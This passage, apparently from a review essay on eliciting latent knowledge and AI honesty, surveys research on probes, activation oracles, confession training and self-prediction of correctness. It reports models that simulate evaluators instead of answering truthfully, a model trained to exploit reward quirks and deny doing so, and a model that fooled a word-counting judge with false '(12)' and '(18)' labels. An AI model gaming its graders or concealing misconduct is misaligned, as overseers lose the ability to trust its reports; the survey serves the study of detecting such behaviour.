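Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs with separate nodes for chance events, an agent's decisions and its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow from a variable to a decision means the agent observes that variable before deciding. A variable is latent for the developers if they can't observe it. The reward they give can't depend directly on such a variable.

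One diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, describes the real environment, and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, describes the agent's beliefs about it. Suppose someone asks the agent about a variable $Y$ and it answers $y$. The answer is truthful if $Y$ really equals $y$. It is honest if $y$ is the agent's best guess given what it observes, written $\mathrm{pa}^D$:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \;\ge\; \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y} \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every possible value } \hat{y}$$

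A football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong because he lacks information. A paranoid referee who overrules his excellent linesmen because he thinks they have taken bribes will also make honest calls that are wrong. He has the information but misunderstands how it came about.

Like the permissive view, this definition requires a system's words to match its beliefs but doesn't require special knowledge of those beliefs. It also leaves out degrees of confidence, as the MASK test does. Friedl and colleagues chose this because chatbots mostly assert facts rather than report probabilities, and they accept that a question about probabilities would need a different definition. So even a complete solution to their problem wouldn't show when a system should abstain.

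Their first main result is that, above some level of capability, an agent's honest answers are exactly the true ones if its observations are enough to settle the value of $Y$. The proof relies on Richens and Everitt's earlier result that an agent which performs almost optimally under a wide range of changes to its environment must have an almost accurate causal model of it. An accurate model would give the true value of $Y$ a probability of 1, and the agent's best guess is correct once its own model gives that value a probability of more than ½.

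The result holds for almost all environments that meet two conditions. The best decision must depend on what the environment is like, and the agent's decision must not affect anything else that determines its reward. A system that only answers questions fits the second condition better than one that also runs a vault.

Under these conditions, rewarding an agent for true answers also rewards it for honest ones. Even when the agent can't be certain of the truth, it maximises its expected reward by giving its best guess. But developers can reward only answers that an evaluator believes are true.

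### Two theorems about evaluators

Friedl and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns from a human engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct. They also want the agent to judge adversarial code whose faults are too subtle for her to find.

Suppose she labels 1,000 pieces of code and gets 50 wrong, while the agent can always tell which are faulty. If her mistakes are random slips, an agent that gives its honest opinion will agree with her 950 times, and it can't expect to do better. But if she always overlooks one kind of timing error, and that accounts for all 50, an agent that also passes this kind of error will agree with her 1,000 times. Friedl and colleagues call such mistakes learnable, because the agent's best guess about her verdict differs from its best guess about the code. Their Theorem 5.1 states that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training,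 every agent that does as well as possible in training is dishonest. It simulates the evaluator. (This theorem needs the same two conditions about the environment.)

Theorem 5.2 covers the more hopeful case in which the engineer makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. An agent that says what is true and an agent that says what the engineer will say then both score perfectly in training, although they give different answers on the adversarial code. If the training method does not favor one over the other, it may produce the agent that simulates the engineer.

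The theorem proves less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a guarantee of honesty from training that depends only on behaviour, but it doesn't make honesty impossible or even unlikely. The result depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which real training may not satisfy. Language models first learn from an enormous amount of human writing, much of it by people saying what they believe, and this could bias later training towards honest reporting. But they learn by predicting what a person would write next, which could bias it the other way. Anyone who relies on this early learning to avoid the theorem's conclusion needs evidence about which tendency is stronger.

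In another respect, the theorems make the problem too easy. They assume that the agent and the developers divide the world into the same variables, so the agent never has to translate between its own concepts and theirs. Christiano and colleagues regard that translation as a crucial part of the problem.

Friedl and colleagues leave open whether developers could do better with feedback from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The theorem would not cover such feedback if the feedback distinguished two agents that behave identically in training.

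### Reading the answer from outside

Elicitation can depend on what happens inside the model without requiring the model to have privileged access to its own states. A probe that detected "diamond gone" in the predictor's activations would protect the diamond as well as a reporter that said "I believe the diamond is gone."

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used a probe to find facts that models fail to express. They gave three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, each about somebody's spouse, a book's author, a product's manufacturer or a musician's record label. Each model generated 1,000 answers per question, and the researchers added the right answer if it hadn't come up. They scored every answer and measured knowledge by $K$, which works like AUROC but compares right answers only with wrong answers to the same question.

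Some scores used only the probabilities in the model's output. The best of these came from asking the model whether an answer was correct and recording the probability it gave to the word "True". The other score came from a linear probe on the model's activations. In all 12 combinations of model and question type, the probe had a higher $K$ than any output-based score. Its average advantage over the best output-based score was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

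One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same code. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The list contained two right answers and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma's output probabilities ranked three pairs correctly, its judgements of whether each answer was true ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

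For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model hadn't produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues also asked the models to state a probability or score, but the results were so poor that they left this measure out of the main comparison. Here the useful information came from inside the model, but a third party was better than the model at extracting it.

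The model's output did not reveal these facts, but the researchers knew them from an answer key. They trained the probe on graded answers to about 2,000 other questions. A probe trained this way could learn to detect "graders would accept this" instead of "this is true", just as a reporter could. Reading activations gives a probe access to the right information, but training still has to make it use that information.

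### Asking questions about activations

Researchers have to train a separate probe for each property. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a more general tool called an activation oracle, a copy of a language model that takes another model's activations as part of its input and answers questions about them in ordinary language. The researchers record activations from the model under study, add them to the oracle's own activations at an early layer, and ask the oracle a question such as "What is the secret word?"

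The oracle learns from about a million examples that don't concern secrets. Some are questions about the instructions a model received, and others are yes-or-no questions about a text. In the rest, the oracle predicts the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. Ordinary text supplies the answers for these predictions, so nobody has to grade them.

Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models that conceal information. In one test, versions of Gemma had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. In another, Llama 3.3 70B secretly followed coded instructions, and the oracle identified them in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier method. On one of three secret-keeping tests, however, the oracle did worse than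 a text-only method in which the researchers start a user's message with words like "The secret is..." and let the model complete it.

An oracle could answer many of its training questions by reconstructing the text from the activations and then answering as any reader would, which would make it rather like the human simulator. To check for this, the researchers taught models the favourite foods, sports and other details of 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt that contained only a name. For the open models, the oracle's accuracy rose from about 5% without training to 14%, and for Claude Haiku 3.5 it was 35%. The names didn't contain the answers, so the oracle must have recovered some answers from what the model had learned.

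Someone guarding a diamond would still want a more reliable oracle. Karvonen and colleagues report that the oracles often guess wrongly and aren't calibrated, because their training didn't teach them to express uncertainty. If an oracle's answer was that the diamond is gone, the guard would also need a prediction of whether that answer is correct. Each oracle began as a copy of the model it was reading, so these tests don't show how well an unrelated system would do.

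### An auditor that shares the model's weights

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) combines access to the model's internals with a first-person report. The researchers give a model an adapter, a small set of extra weights that can be switched on and off. The model writes its response with the adapter off. The researchers then switch the adapter on, and an "honest persona" reviews the response and ends with a verdict of pass or fail. Users never see the review, and it can't affect the response.

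The main test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that had learned to exploit invented quirks in how its training supposedly rewarded responses. One quirk was a preference for responses that mention the populations of countries, even where irrelevant. The model had also learned to deny exploiting these quirks, and without the adapter it never admitted to doing so.

| Reviewer | Flagged responses that exploited a quirk | Passed clean responses | Average |
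|---|---|---|---|
| The model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B, reading the text | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Honest persona | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The adapter's reviews often described these quirks correctly, even though none of its training examples contained them. This is strong evidence that training can bring out knowledge that a model otherwise conceals.

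The result is weaker evidence that an outsider couldn't have done as well. Ordinary Llama had no information about the quirks, so it had no basis for flagging an odd mention of a country's population. An outsider with a list of the quirks could have searched the text for them, but Dietz and colleagues didn't test one. The 24-point gap therefore combines the advantages of seeing inside the model and knowing what to look for.

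Another result suggests that what the model had learned mattered more than what it was computing as it wrote. In one variant, the adapter stayed off until the response was finished, so the persona worked from the internal states that had produced the response. In the other, the adapter was on while the model reread the whole conversation, which altered those states. The first variant averaged 84.8% or 87.3%, depending on the training data, and the second averaged 96.0% with either training set. Dietz and colleagues suggest that an adapter that is on throughout may learn to amplify signs of misconduct as the model rereads the conversation.

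They were aware of the human simulator problem. If someone who saw only the response could have written the training reviews, the persona would most easily learn to imitate that person. So they had the target model respond to each task twice, once under instructions that encouraged bad behaviour and once under neutral ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote the reviews after seeing both responses.

To see whether this had worked, they trained Gemma 3 12B to review its own responses, then swapped the instructions so that they no longer matched the responses. Its accuracy fell by 9.2 percentage points. When they repeated this with Gemma reviewing responses by Qwen3-14B, its accuracy fell by 4.5 points. Gemma couldn't have had inside knowledge of why Qwen responded as it did, so Dietz and colleagues attribute the difference of 4.7 points to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning, and the rest to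 superficial cues. The design is clever, but the estimate is fragile because it subtracts one drop from another, and the two drops come from different sets of responses.

With Qwen3-14B, the persona was right 93.9% of the time on kinds of misconduct that both it and the linear probe had trained on, compared with 88.2% for the probe. On new kinds the gap widened, to 90.6% against 81.0%. A third-person reader can replace a self-report in principle, but here the self-report was more accurate and transferred better. An activation oracle would have been a fairer comparison, since a linear probe computes a single weighted sum, while the persona can use the whole model and write out its reasons before giving a verdict.

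### Confession and honest error

The persona was poor at detecting one kind of misconduct, made-up statistics, unless its training included examples of it. Dietz and colleagues suspect that a model represents what it is doing when it flatters a user or games a test, but can invent a number without representing it as false. If so, the persona may have no representation of the falsehood to report.

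OpenAI met a similar limit when it trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to follow its answer with a separate report on whether it had obeyed its instructions (*How confessions can keep language models honest*, 2025). A judge rewarded the report only for honesty, and nothing in the report affected the reward for the answer. In tests designed to elicit misbehaviour, the model broke the rules and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. Almost all of these failures occurred when the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't realised it had made a mistake.

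In one experiment, a model had to write sentences of alternately 12 and 18 words for a judge that was bad at counting. It learned to fool the judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever the true count. The same judge graded the model's confessions, yet by the end of training the model admitted nearly all its failures. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that confessing is often easier than maintaining a lie, because the model can show the judge exactly what it did wrong. A judge that can't reliably count the words in every sentence of a text can still check one sentence that the model points out.

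That explanation also suggests that confession training might fail in the SmartVault. A reporter that admitted to tampering might have no evidence that a human could follow, so the judge might mark a true confession as false. Reporting that everything was fine would be safer for the reporter. Confession training works best when the judge could have recognised the misconduct with a little help, but latent knowledge is a problem mainly when the judge couldn't have recognised it even with that help.

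The success of confessions also doesn't show that models benefit from access to their own internals. Barak and colleagues point out that the confessing model shares its weights and activations with the model that answered, but they hadn't tested whether it reports its own behaviour more accurately than another model's.

Models trained to confess misconduct can also confess factual errors. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of OpenAI's results, the model made something up and admitted it in 39.2% of cases across five tests of hallucination. It made something up without admitting it in only 2.9%, and in another 11% it confessed to a hallucination that hadn't happened. Training can also carry over in the other direction. According to Dietz and colleagues, *Spilling the Beans* (2025) found that models trained to admit mistakes on simple factual questions became more likely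 to admit hidden objectives.

The important distinction seems to be whether the model represents the problem at all. A model that guesses a prizewinner's name may represent its own uncertainty, which it could then confess. If the model is confidently wrong, both an honest confession and a perfect direct translator will repeat the error.

When an attempt to elicit knowledge from a model fails, it is hard to tell whether the model lacks the knowledge. In the experiment by Gekhman and colleagues, all 1,000 answers were wrong for 56% of the questions. The probe ranked the right answer first for about a sixth of those questions. For the rest, the model may never have learned the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

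## Whether outside predictors do as well as the model itself

If only accuracy matters for abstention, the importance of self-knowledge depends largely on whether outside predictors can judge a model's answers as accurately as the model can. Early research mainly tested the model's own judgments. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues showed models a question with a proposed answer and measured the probability the models gave to the answer being true. The larger models' probabilities were reasonably well calibrated. The study also trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer it correctly.

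Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* that asking models for their confidence is not enough, and that they need training on graded answers. They also found that models trained this way could estimate the uncertainty of other models. According to Xiao and colleagues, Shrivastava and colleagues found in 2023 that Llama models not trained for this task could sometimes give better confidence estimates for GPT models' answers than the GPT models gave themselves. Because this skill works on other models, it may have little to do with self-knowledge.

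### Judging with and without the answer

Xiao and colleagues tested this by training two models of similar size, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, to each predict both its own correctness and the other's on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. The predictor saw the question and the response in one version, but only the question in the other, where it therefore couldn't check the answer.

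With only the question, Llama predicted its own correctness with 77.6% accuracy, and Qwen predicted Llama's with 78.2%. These two figures can't show much, because Llama gets 78.3% of MMLU questions right. A program that always predicted "right" would do about as well as either model. The AUROCs are more informative:

| Predictor | Model it judges | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
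| Llama3-70B | Llama3-70B | 0.747 | 0.788 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Llama3-70B | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B | 0.732 | 0.784 |

When the two models are given only the question, Qwen leads by 0.006 in judging Llama and by 0.031 in judging Qwen. If Qwen were simply the better predictor, its lead should be the same in both cases, so the two models' self-knowledge combined accounts for at most the difference of 0.025. With about 3,500 test questions, that difference could be due to chance.

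Seeing the response helps Qwen much more than Llama. Qwen gets 83.5% of the questions right, so it can often tell that Llama has chosen a wrong answer. When Llama judges its own wrong answer, it usually still lacks the fact it needed. The gap can be much wider between models of very different ability. Gemma3-4B judged its own responses correctly 68.7% of the time, while the larger Gemma3-27B judged them correctly 83.1% of the time. Gemma3-4B judged Gemma3-27B's responses with 79.4% accuracy, hardly better than the roughly 78.8% it would have scored by always predicting "right".

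Training might have hidden some of the models' original self-knowledge, so Xiao and colleagues also had five small untrained models judge one another. Qwen3-8B, a strong model for its size, was the best judge of all five, with AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.84. When the models judged themselves, their AUROCs ranged from 0.59 to 0.79.

### A predictor trained on eight models' records

If predicting correctness is a general skill, a predictor should learn it better from many models' records than from one model's. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the graded responses of eight models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, and told it which model wrote each one. On MMLU, its predictions were on average 2.2 percentage points more accurate than those of predictors trained on a single model's record, and its AUROC was 0.041 higher. It also worked on models outside its training data. Its AUROC for Phi-3-mini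 was 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a predictor trained on Phi-3-mini's own record.

They then used it as a filter on Llama3-70B's answers. At a 5% error rate among released answers, it let through answers to 30.0 percentage points more of the questions than a filter based on Llama's own confidence, and 10.8 points more than one trained only on Llama's record.

The larger figure exaggerates what an outside predictor adds. Llama's "own confidence" here is the probability it gave to the word "yes" when asked, without training for the task, if its response was right. That confidence had an AUROC of 0.584, not far above chance, while the outside predictor had learned from roughly 80,000 graded responses. The smaller figure compares two outside predictors, so neither figure compares an outside predictor with a well-trained self-report. Some newer models are also much better at judging their own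 responses without this training. Qwen3-32B's untrained confidence had an AUROC of 0.861, and the eight-model predictor scored 0.877 on the same responses.

In the cleanest comparison, Qwen3-8B judged itself, with an AUROC of 0.835 after training on its own record and 0.867 after training on all eight records. The judge was the same both times, so the improvement came from other models' records. Records can also be more useful than self-knowledge for predicting behaviour other than correctness. In *Strangers to Themselves* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 predicted models' behaviour from their past results better than the models did from the same results.

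The eight-model predictor may not be entirely an outside predictor, because some of what it detects may be confidence that the judged model has expressed in its response. When it judged Llama3.1-8B, its AUROC was 0.781 from the question alone, 0.852 when it also saw which option Llama chose, and 0.890 when it saw the full response. The last increase comes from how Llama worded and explained its choice. For example, "I believe the answer is 4" gives the predictor different evidence than "4" alone.

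### Public and private signals

Ashuach and colleagues avoided this problem by predicting correctness before the model wrote anything. They trained two kinds of probe on a target model's graded answers to predict whether it would answer a question correctly. The self-probe used the target's activations, while the outside probe used those of a different model that had read the same question. The two should do about equally well if only public features of the question predict correctness, but the self-probe should do better if the target also has private signals, such as successful retrieval of the fact.

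The experiments used Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, with three sets of factual questions and two sets of mathematics questions. On the full test sets, the self-probes had no general advantage. Gemma's self-probe was slightly ahead on factual questions. But Gemma's activations were also usually the best outside source for predicting the other models, which suggests that Gemma simply represents questions better.

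Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between the models was hiding a real advantage. Any two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones. A private sign that Llama will get a question right is therefore also decent evidence that Qwen will, so an outside probe on Llama can use that sign in place of Qwen's private signal, which it can't access.

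So they tested the same probes on only the questions that exactly one of the two models had answered correctly. For Gemma and Llama on TriviaQA, that left 1,588 of 10,000 questions. On these subsets, self-probes beat outside probes by about 5% for every model and every set of factual questions. They had no advantage in mathematics, perhaps because any capable reader can see whether a problem is hard. The factual advantage first appeared roughly a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew from there, which would make sense if it reflects the retrieval of facts from memory.

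The 5% is the share of the gap between the outside probe's AUROC and a perfect 1 that the self-probe closes. When Ashuach and colleagues added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B, the self-probe for Gemma on TriviaQA led by 0.034, or 6.8% of that gap. The outside probe's AUROC was therefore about 0.50 and the self-probe's about 0.53, both close to guessing. Across the factual datasets, the self-probe's lead was between 0 and 0.034 when averaged over layers and reached 0.081 at the best layer.

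### What the disagreement gap shows

Selecting disagreements makes the outside probe's stand-in misleading, not just uninformative. The probe has learned that the target is probably right when the other model is likely to be right, but on the disagreement subset, the target is wrong every time the other model is right.

A made-up case shows how much this can matter. Suppose a target and a peer answer the same 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600, both are wrong on 200, only the target is right on 100, and only the peer is right on the other 100. The outside probe reads the peer's private signal perfectly and predicts that the target will be right whenever the peer is. The self-probe has no private information and relies on how hard the question looks.

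| Correct predictions | Models agree (800) | Models disagree (200) | All (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside probe | 800 | 0 | 800 |
| Self-probe | 700 | 100 | 800 |

The probes tie overall, and the self-probe wins by 50 percentage points on the disagreements, though it knows nothing private about the target.

Ashuach and colleagues consider a different explanation, that questions on which models disagree tend to be borderline, and borderline questions might alter activations in a way that favours self-probes. They argue that extra difficulty should hurt both kinds of probe equally, whereas the outside probes got much worse and the self-probes kept an advantage. But outside probes would also get much worse if their best signal now pointed the wrong way, so this argument doesn't rule out such a reversal.

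The gap between self-probes and outside probes is still evidence of a private signal, even if it arises because the other model's private signal misleads the outside probe. If neither model in a pair had a private signal, both probes would rely on public features, and there would be no reason for each model's self-probe to beat the outside probe. Self-probes won in every factual pairing of the three models, so at most one of the three could lack a private signal. Activations therefore seem to carry private information about factual correctness.

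The gap doesn't measure how much this information would add to what an outsider already has. A better test would be to train one probe on the peer's activations and another on both models' activations, then compare them on all the questions. The difference would show how much the target's own activations contribute beyond the peer's.

The mathematics results also call for caution. On GSM1K, a set of school-level problems, outside probes at the best layer beat the self-probes of the three smaller models by 0.09 to 0.145, which is more than any advantage self-probes had on factual questions. A lack of private knowledge might explain a tie, but not why a model's own activations would be so much worse. The GSM1K disagreement subsets had only 142 to 216 questions, so much of the gap may be due to chance.

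### What a fifth of the questions can change

Even a real advantage on the disagreements may hardly affect abstention. In the made-up case, the target gets 700 questions right and 300 wrong, which makes 210,000 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Only 10,000 of these pairs, under 5%, have both answers in the disagreement subset, so raising the AUROC within the subset by 0.03 adds about 0.001 to the overall AUROC.

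Private information could also help with pairs that have only one answer in the subset, but the full test already counts those pairs. In the full test, the difference between the self-probe and the best outside probe on factual questions ranged from −0.014 to 0.021. The two probes are nearly tied on this comparison, which is the relevant one for someone choosing a single predictor for a filter.

A much stronger private signal would be valuable. Half of the 200 contested answers are right, so with a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, giving them all would score 100 − 300 = −200. Withholding them all would score 0, and using a perfect signal to give only the right ones would score 100. But a signal with an AUROC of 0.53 is unlikely to help, because it would have to pick out a group in which more than three-quarters of the answers are right.

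### Whether models act on what they know

A probe may find private information that the model never uses. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, tested whether models act on their own confidence, without asking them to report it. In the Delegate Game, a model first sees how a teammate did on an earlier batch of questions. It then answers each new question itself or hands it to the teammate, with the goal of maximising the team's correct answers. Ackerman had already recorded which questions the model could answer alone, so a model that acts on accurate confidence should hand over mostly the ones it had got wrong.

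He gave the game to models from six companies, released between early 2024 and August 2025, using graduate-level science questions and SimpleQA. The main measure is the partial correlation between whether a model got a question right earlier and whether it chose to answer it in the game, controlling for visible features such as the question's length and topic. Zero means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Many models scored above zero, and newer ones tended to score higher, but the highest score was 0.3.

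That measure gives lower scores to models whose confidence is a poor guide to correctness, even if they use it well. So Ackerman also compared decisions with how evenly a model had spread its probability over the answer options. This correlation reached almost 0.5, so models seem to use some internal signal of confidence, but they also rely on visible features of the questions. Their estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer, combined with other visible features, often predicted their choices as well as their own record did. Nearly 30% of the visible features that influenced decisions pushed them in the wrong direction. For example, several models handed over more questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

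Ackerman's tests don't include an outside predictor with a comparable record, so they can't show that the internal signal was unavailable to an outsider. They do compare the models with a very simple outside policy of giving every question to whichever player is better overall. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet beat this policy, by 5.4 points on the science questions and 8.6 on SimpleQA, and most models scored well below it.

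Some of that shortfall comes from a poor choice of cut-off. Several models were reluctant to hand over any questions, even to a teammate with a perfect record. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the project, describes a version in which models had no teammate but could pass. The same models again tended to answer too often or too rarely.

### Asking other models

An outsider can also answer the question itself and see whether it agrees with the target. This requires no graded data. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) compared this method with self-consistency, the share of a model's own repeated samples that give its most common answer. For Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU, agreement with two larger models from other families predicted errors better than 100 of Qwen's own samples, but a typical pair of peers was not significantly better. Results for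 four other models varied:

| Target model | AUROC, agreement with two peers | AUROC, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 0.869 | 0.677 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.820 | 0.699 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.813 | 0.759 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.801 | 0.809 |

Other models help because they make somewhat different mistakes. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that the average correlation between errors was 0.68 for repeated samples from one model, 0.52 for models in the same family and 0.47 for models from different families, which is still high. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) found that confident errors recur across models from different companies more often than chance would explain. Self-consistency was least useful for the most consistent frontier model. On 77% of the graduate-level science cases, at least 80% of its samples agreed on an answer, and in 48% of those cases that answer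 was wrong.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, ranging from Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could answer questions on general knowledge, law, mathematics and scientific programming. In seven comparisons, Moran and Whiting asked one model about each question 20 times and used the share of "yes" replies to predict whether it would be right. They then made the same prediction from the average of one reply from every model. The group average predicted better in six comparisons and practically tied in the seventh. For Claude 3 Haiku on general-knowledge questions, the AUROC was 0.622 from its own replies and 0.750 from the group's.

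The other models had no information about Haiku. Each was replying about itself, and their combined replies measured how hard the question was for language models in general. When one model said it could answer a question and another said it couldn't, the confident one was barely more likely to do better. On most tests, this advantage disappeared when the two models had similar overall ability.

In mathematics, the apparent exception, the reasoning models often solved the problem before saying whether they could. Moran and Whiting don't count this as the kind of self-knowledge they were looking for. For abstention, though, trying the problem is a good way to find out whether the model can solve it, and an outsider can try it too.

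Yes-or-no replies are a crude measure of confidence, so the models may have more self-knowledge than this method can detect. The seven comparisons also mostly used older models such as GPT-4o. Together with the probe results, the comparisons suggest that any private information is easier to find in a model's activations than in its replies.

### New subjects

A predictor that works well in one subject may not work as well in another. When Xiao and colleagues applied the eight-model predictor trained on MMLU to TriviaQA, it ranked answers as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.896 against 0.895. But its calibration error was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA-trained predictor. A filter with a cut-off of 0.75 would therefore have accepted too many or too few answers, even though the ranking was good.

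A curve fitted to only 5% of the TriviaQA responses, about 700 graded examples, converted the predictor's scores into observed frequencies. This reduced the calibration error to 0.031 without changing the ranking. The correction works only if the predictor's ranking still holds on the new dataset. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that predictors that see only the question transfer well between sets of factual questions but much worse from factual questions to mathematics.

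Predictors built from the model itself have a similar weakness. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudever (2026) trained ten open models to predict their own accuracy on multiple-choice questions before answering them. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, a readout from the final layer correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on new topics.

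The trained confidence followed accuracy on questions close to the training data, but on more distant questions it followed consistency, meaning how strongly the model favoured one option, right or wrong. After training on medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B's confidence on new medical topics had a correlation of 0.94 with its consistency and 0.81 with its accuracy. Its confidence was therefore far too high on many questions where it reliably chose the same wrong answer. A knowledgeable outsider could catch some of those errors, which can't be detected from the model's own consistency.

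### New versions of the model

Developers update models often, and a predictor trained on the old version's record may be out of date for the new one. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (Wang, Hofweber and colleagues, 2026) studied this with saved versions of three open models from different stages of training. The simplest predictor reused an early version's confidence in its own answers, with no data from the later versions. Its AUROC for the later versions on TriviaQA was still about 0.83 to 0.85, because a model retains most of what it knows early on.

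A predictor can therefore have high average accuracy while detecting none of what has changed. To test for this, Wang and colleagues selected questions that one version of the model answered correctly and another got wrong, then checked which answer received more confidence. A predictor that reuses old scores gives both answers the same number, so it can do no better than chance. This test is fairer than one based on disagreements between different models, because a predictor that relies only on the question scores at chance rather than below it.

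Self-consistency, which needs no graded data, favoured the right version 63% to 68% of the time on TriviaQA, with improvements and losses counted equally. Predictors trained on the later versions' graded answers scored 67% to 69%. An earlier version of the same model scored 61% to 64% when judging the later versions' answers. So access to the current model helped by less than five percentage points.

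Wang and colleagues also tried Xiao and colleagues' outside predictor, which is based on Qwen3-8B. On these changed questions, it did as well as the specially trained predictor for Olmo 3 7B, but much worse for Marin 8B and Olmo 3 32B. Qwen3-8B could correctly answer fewer of the questions on which those two models had changed. The predictor had apparently done well on Olmo 3 7B by checking the answers against its own knowledge, which doesn't help with questions that the target model can answer and the predictor can't.

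Updates also turn some of a model's right answers into wrong ones. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for signs of which answers these would be. Low confidence from the old version was a useful sign for multiple-choice questions, but a weaker one for mathematics and weaker still for programming. To keep an outside filter accurate, a developer therefore has to grade fresh answers after each update.

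### What an outsider needs

The main requirement for an outside predictor is usually graded answers. Xiao and colleagues used about 10,000 per model, though their results for Phi-3-mini show that a new model may need none if the predictor has learned from enough others. A new subject may need several hundred. Probes and trained self-reports need graded answers too. Only untrained self-reports, self-consistency and agreement with peers work without them, and none of these methods can be tested on questions that nobody can grade.

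Computation is a smaller obstacle. Xiao and colleagues' predictor reads each response once and takes about an eighth of a second. Checking agreement with two peer models of 22 and 9 billion parameters takes about as much computation as generating four or five extra answers from a 7-billion-parameter model, far less than sampling that model 100 times. An untrained self-report takes even less, because the model has already read the question and only needs to add a few words.

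Outside predictors have the most trouble making up for a lack of subject knowledge. They match or beat a model's own predictions when they know at least as much about the subject as the model does, or when any reader can tell how hard a question is. Model size alone doesn't determine how well they do. Qwen3-8B predicted the correctness of Llama3-70B well on MMLU, where it knew many of the answers, but it struggled to predict the correctness of the 8-billion-parameter Marin model on questions it couldn't answer itself.

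The developer of the strongest model in a field may have no equally accurate model to compare it with. An outside predictor can still learn which kinds of question the strongest model tends to get wrong and detect hesitant wording, but it can no longer check the answers. For facts that only the strongest model can supply, the best remaining evidence is likely to come from that model's own samples and activations, which the developer can collect without asking the model how confident it is.

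## Whether models' reports about themselves draw on their own states

A private signal in a model's activations does not make the model more honest unless it affects what the model says. A well-calibrated "60% sure" may come from how strongly the model favours its answer, or merely from how obscure the question looks. Both views of honesty require at least the first.

Researchers have tried two ways of testing whether a model's reports about itself draw on its own states. One compares the model's reports with an outsider's reports about it. The other changes the model's internal state and checks whether its report changes too.

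### Predicting one's own behaviour

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, established the method of comparing a model's predictions about itself with an outsider's. They recorded how a model responded to many prompts, then trained it to answer questions about how it would respond, such as what the second character of its answer would be. They trained another model on the same record, and both models then predicted the first model's behaviour on new prompts. If the record contained all the useful information, a capable outsider should have done as well as the model itself.

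Binder and colleagues found that Llama 3 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time, compared with 31.8% for another model trained on records of Llama's behaviour. When they changed a model's behaviour by further training, its predictions about itself also changed, as one would expect if they depended on its current state.

The advantage had limits. On questions about long responses, models often did no better than always guessing the most common behaviour. They also had no advantage in predicting whether a hint or a follow-up question would sway their answers (74.5% for the model itself, 76.5% for the outsider). The training didn't clearly improve their scores on a broader test of what models know about themselves and their situation.

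Self-simulation would explain much of this pattern. Suppose someone asks a model for the second letter of the answer it would give to "What is the capital of Australia?" The model can compute "Canberra" internally and read off the "a". It uses information that an outsider lacks, the answer it is about to give, but it doesn't have to examine itself. This method fails for long responses because a model can't compute a whole essay before it writes the first word. Predicting the effect of a hint would require two simulations, one with the hint and one without.

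When a model judges its confidence in an answer by working through the question again, the process resembles Evans's account of how people find out what they believe. If the model reconsiders who won an award, is undecided between two names and answers "I'm 60% sure", it is reporting a state it is really in, though perhaps not the one that produced its original draft.

### Explaining one's own workings

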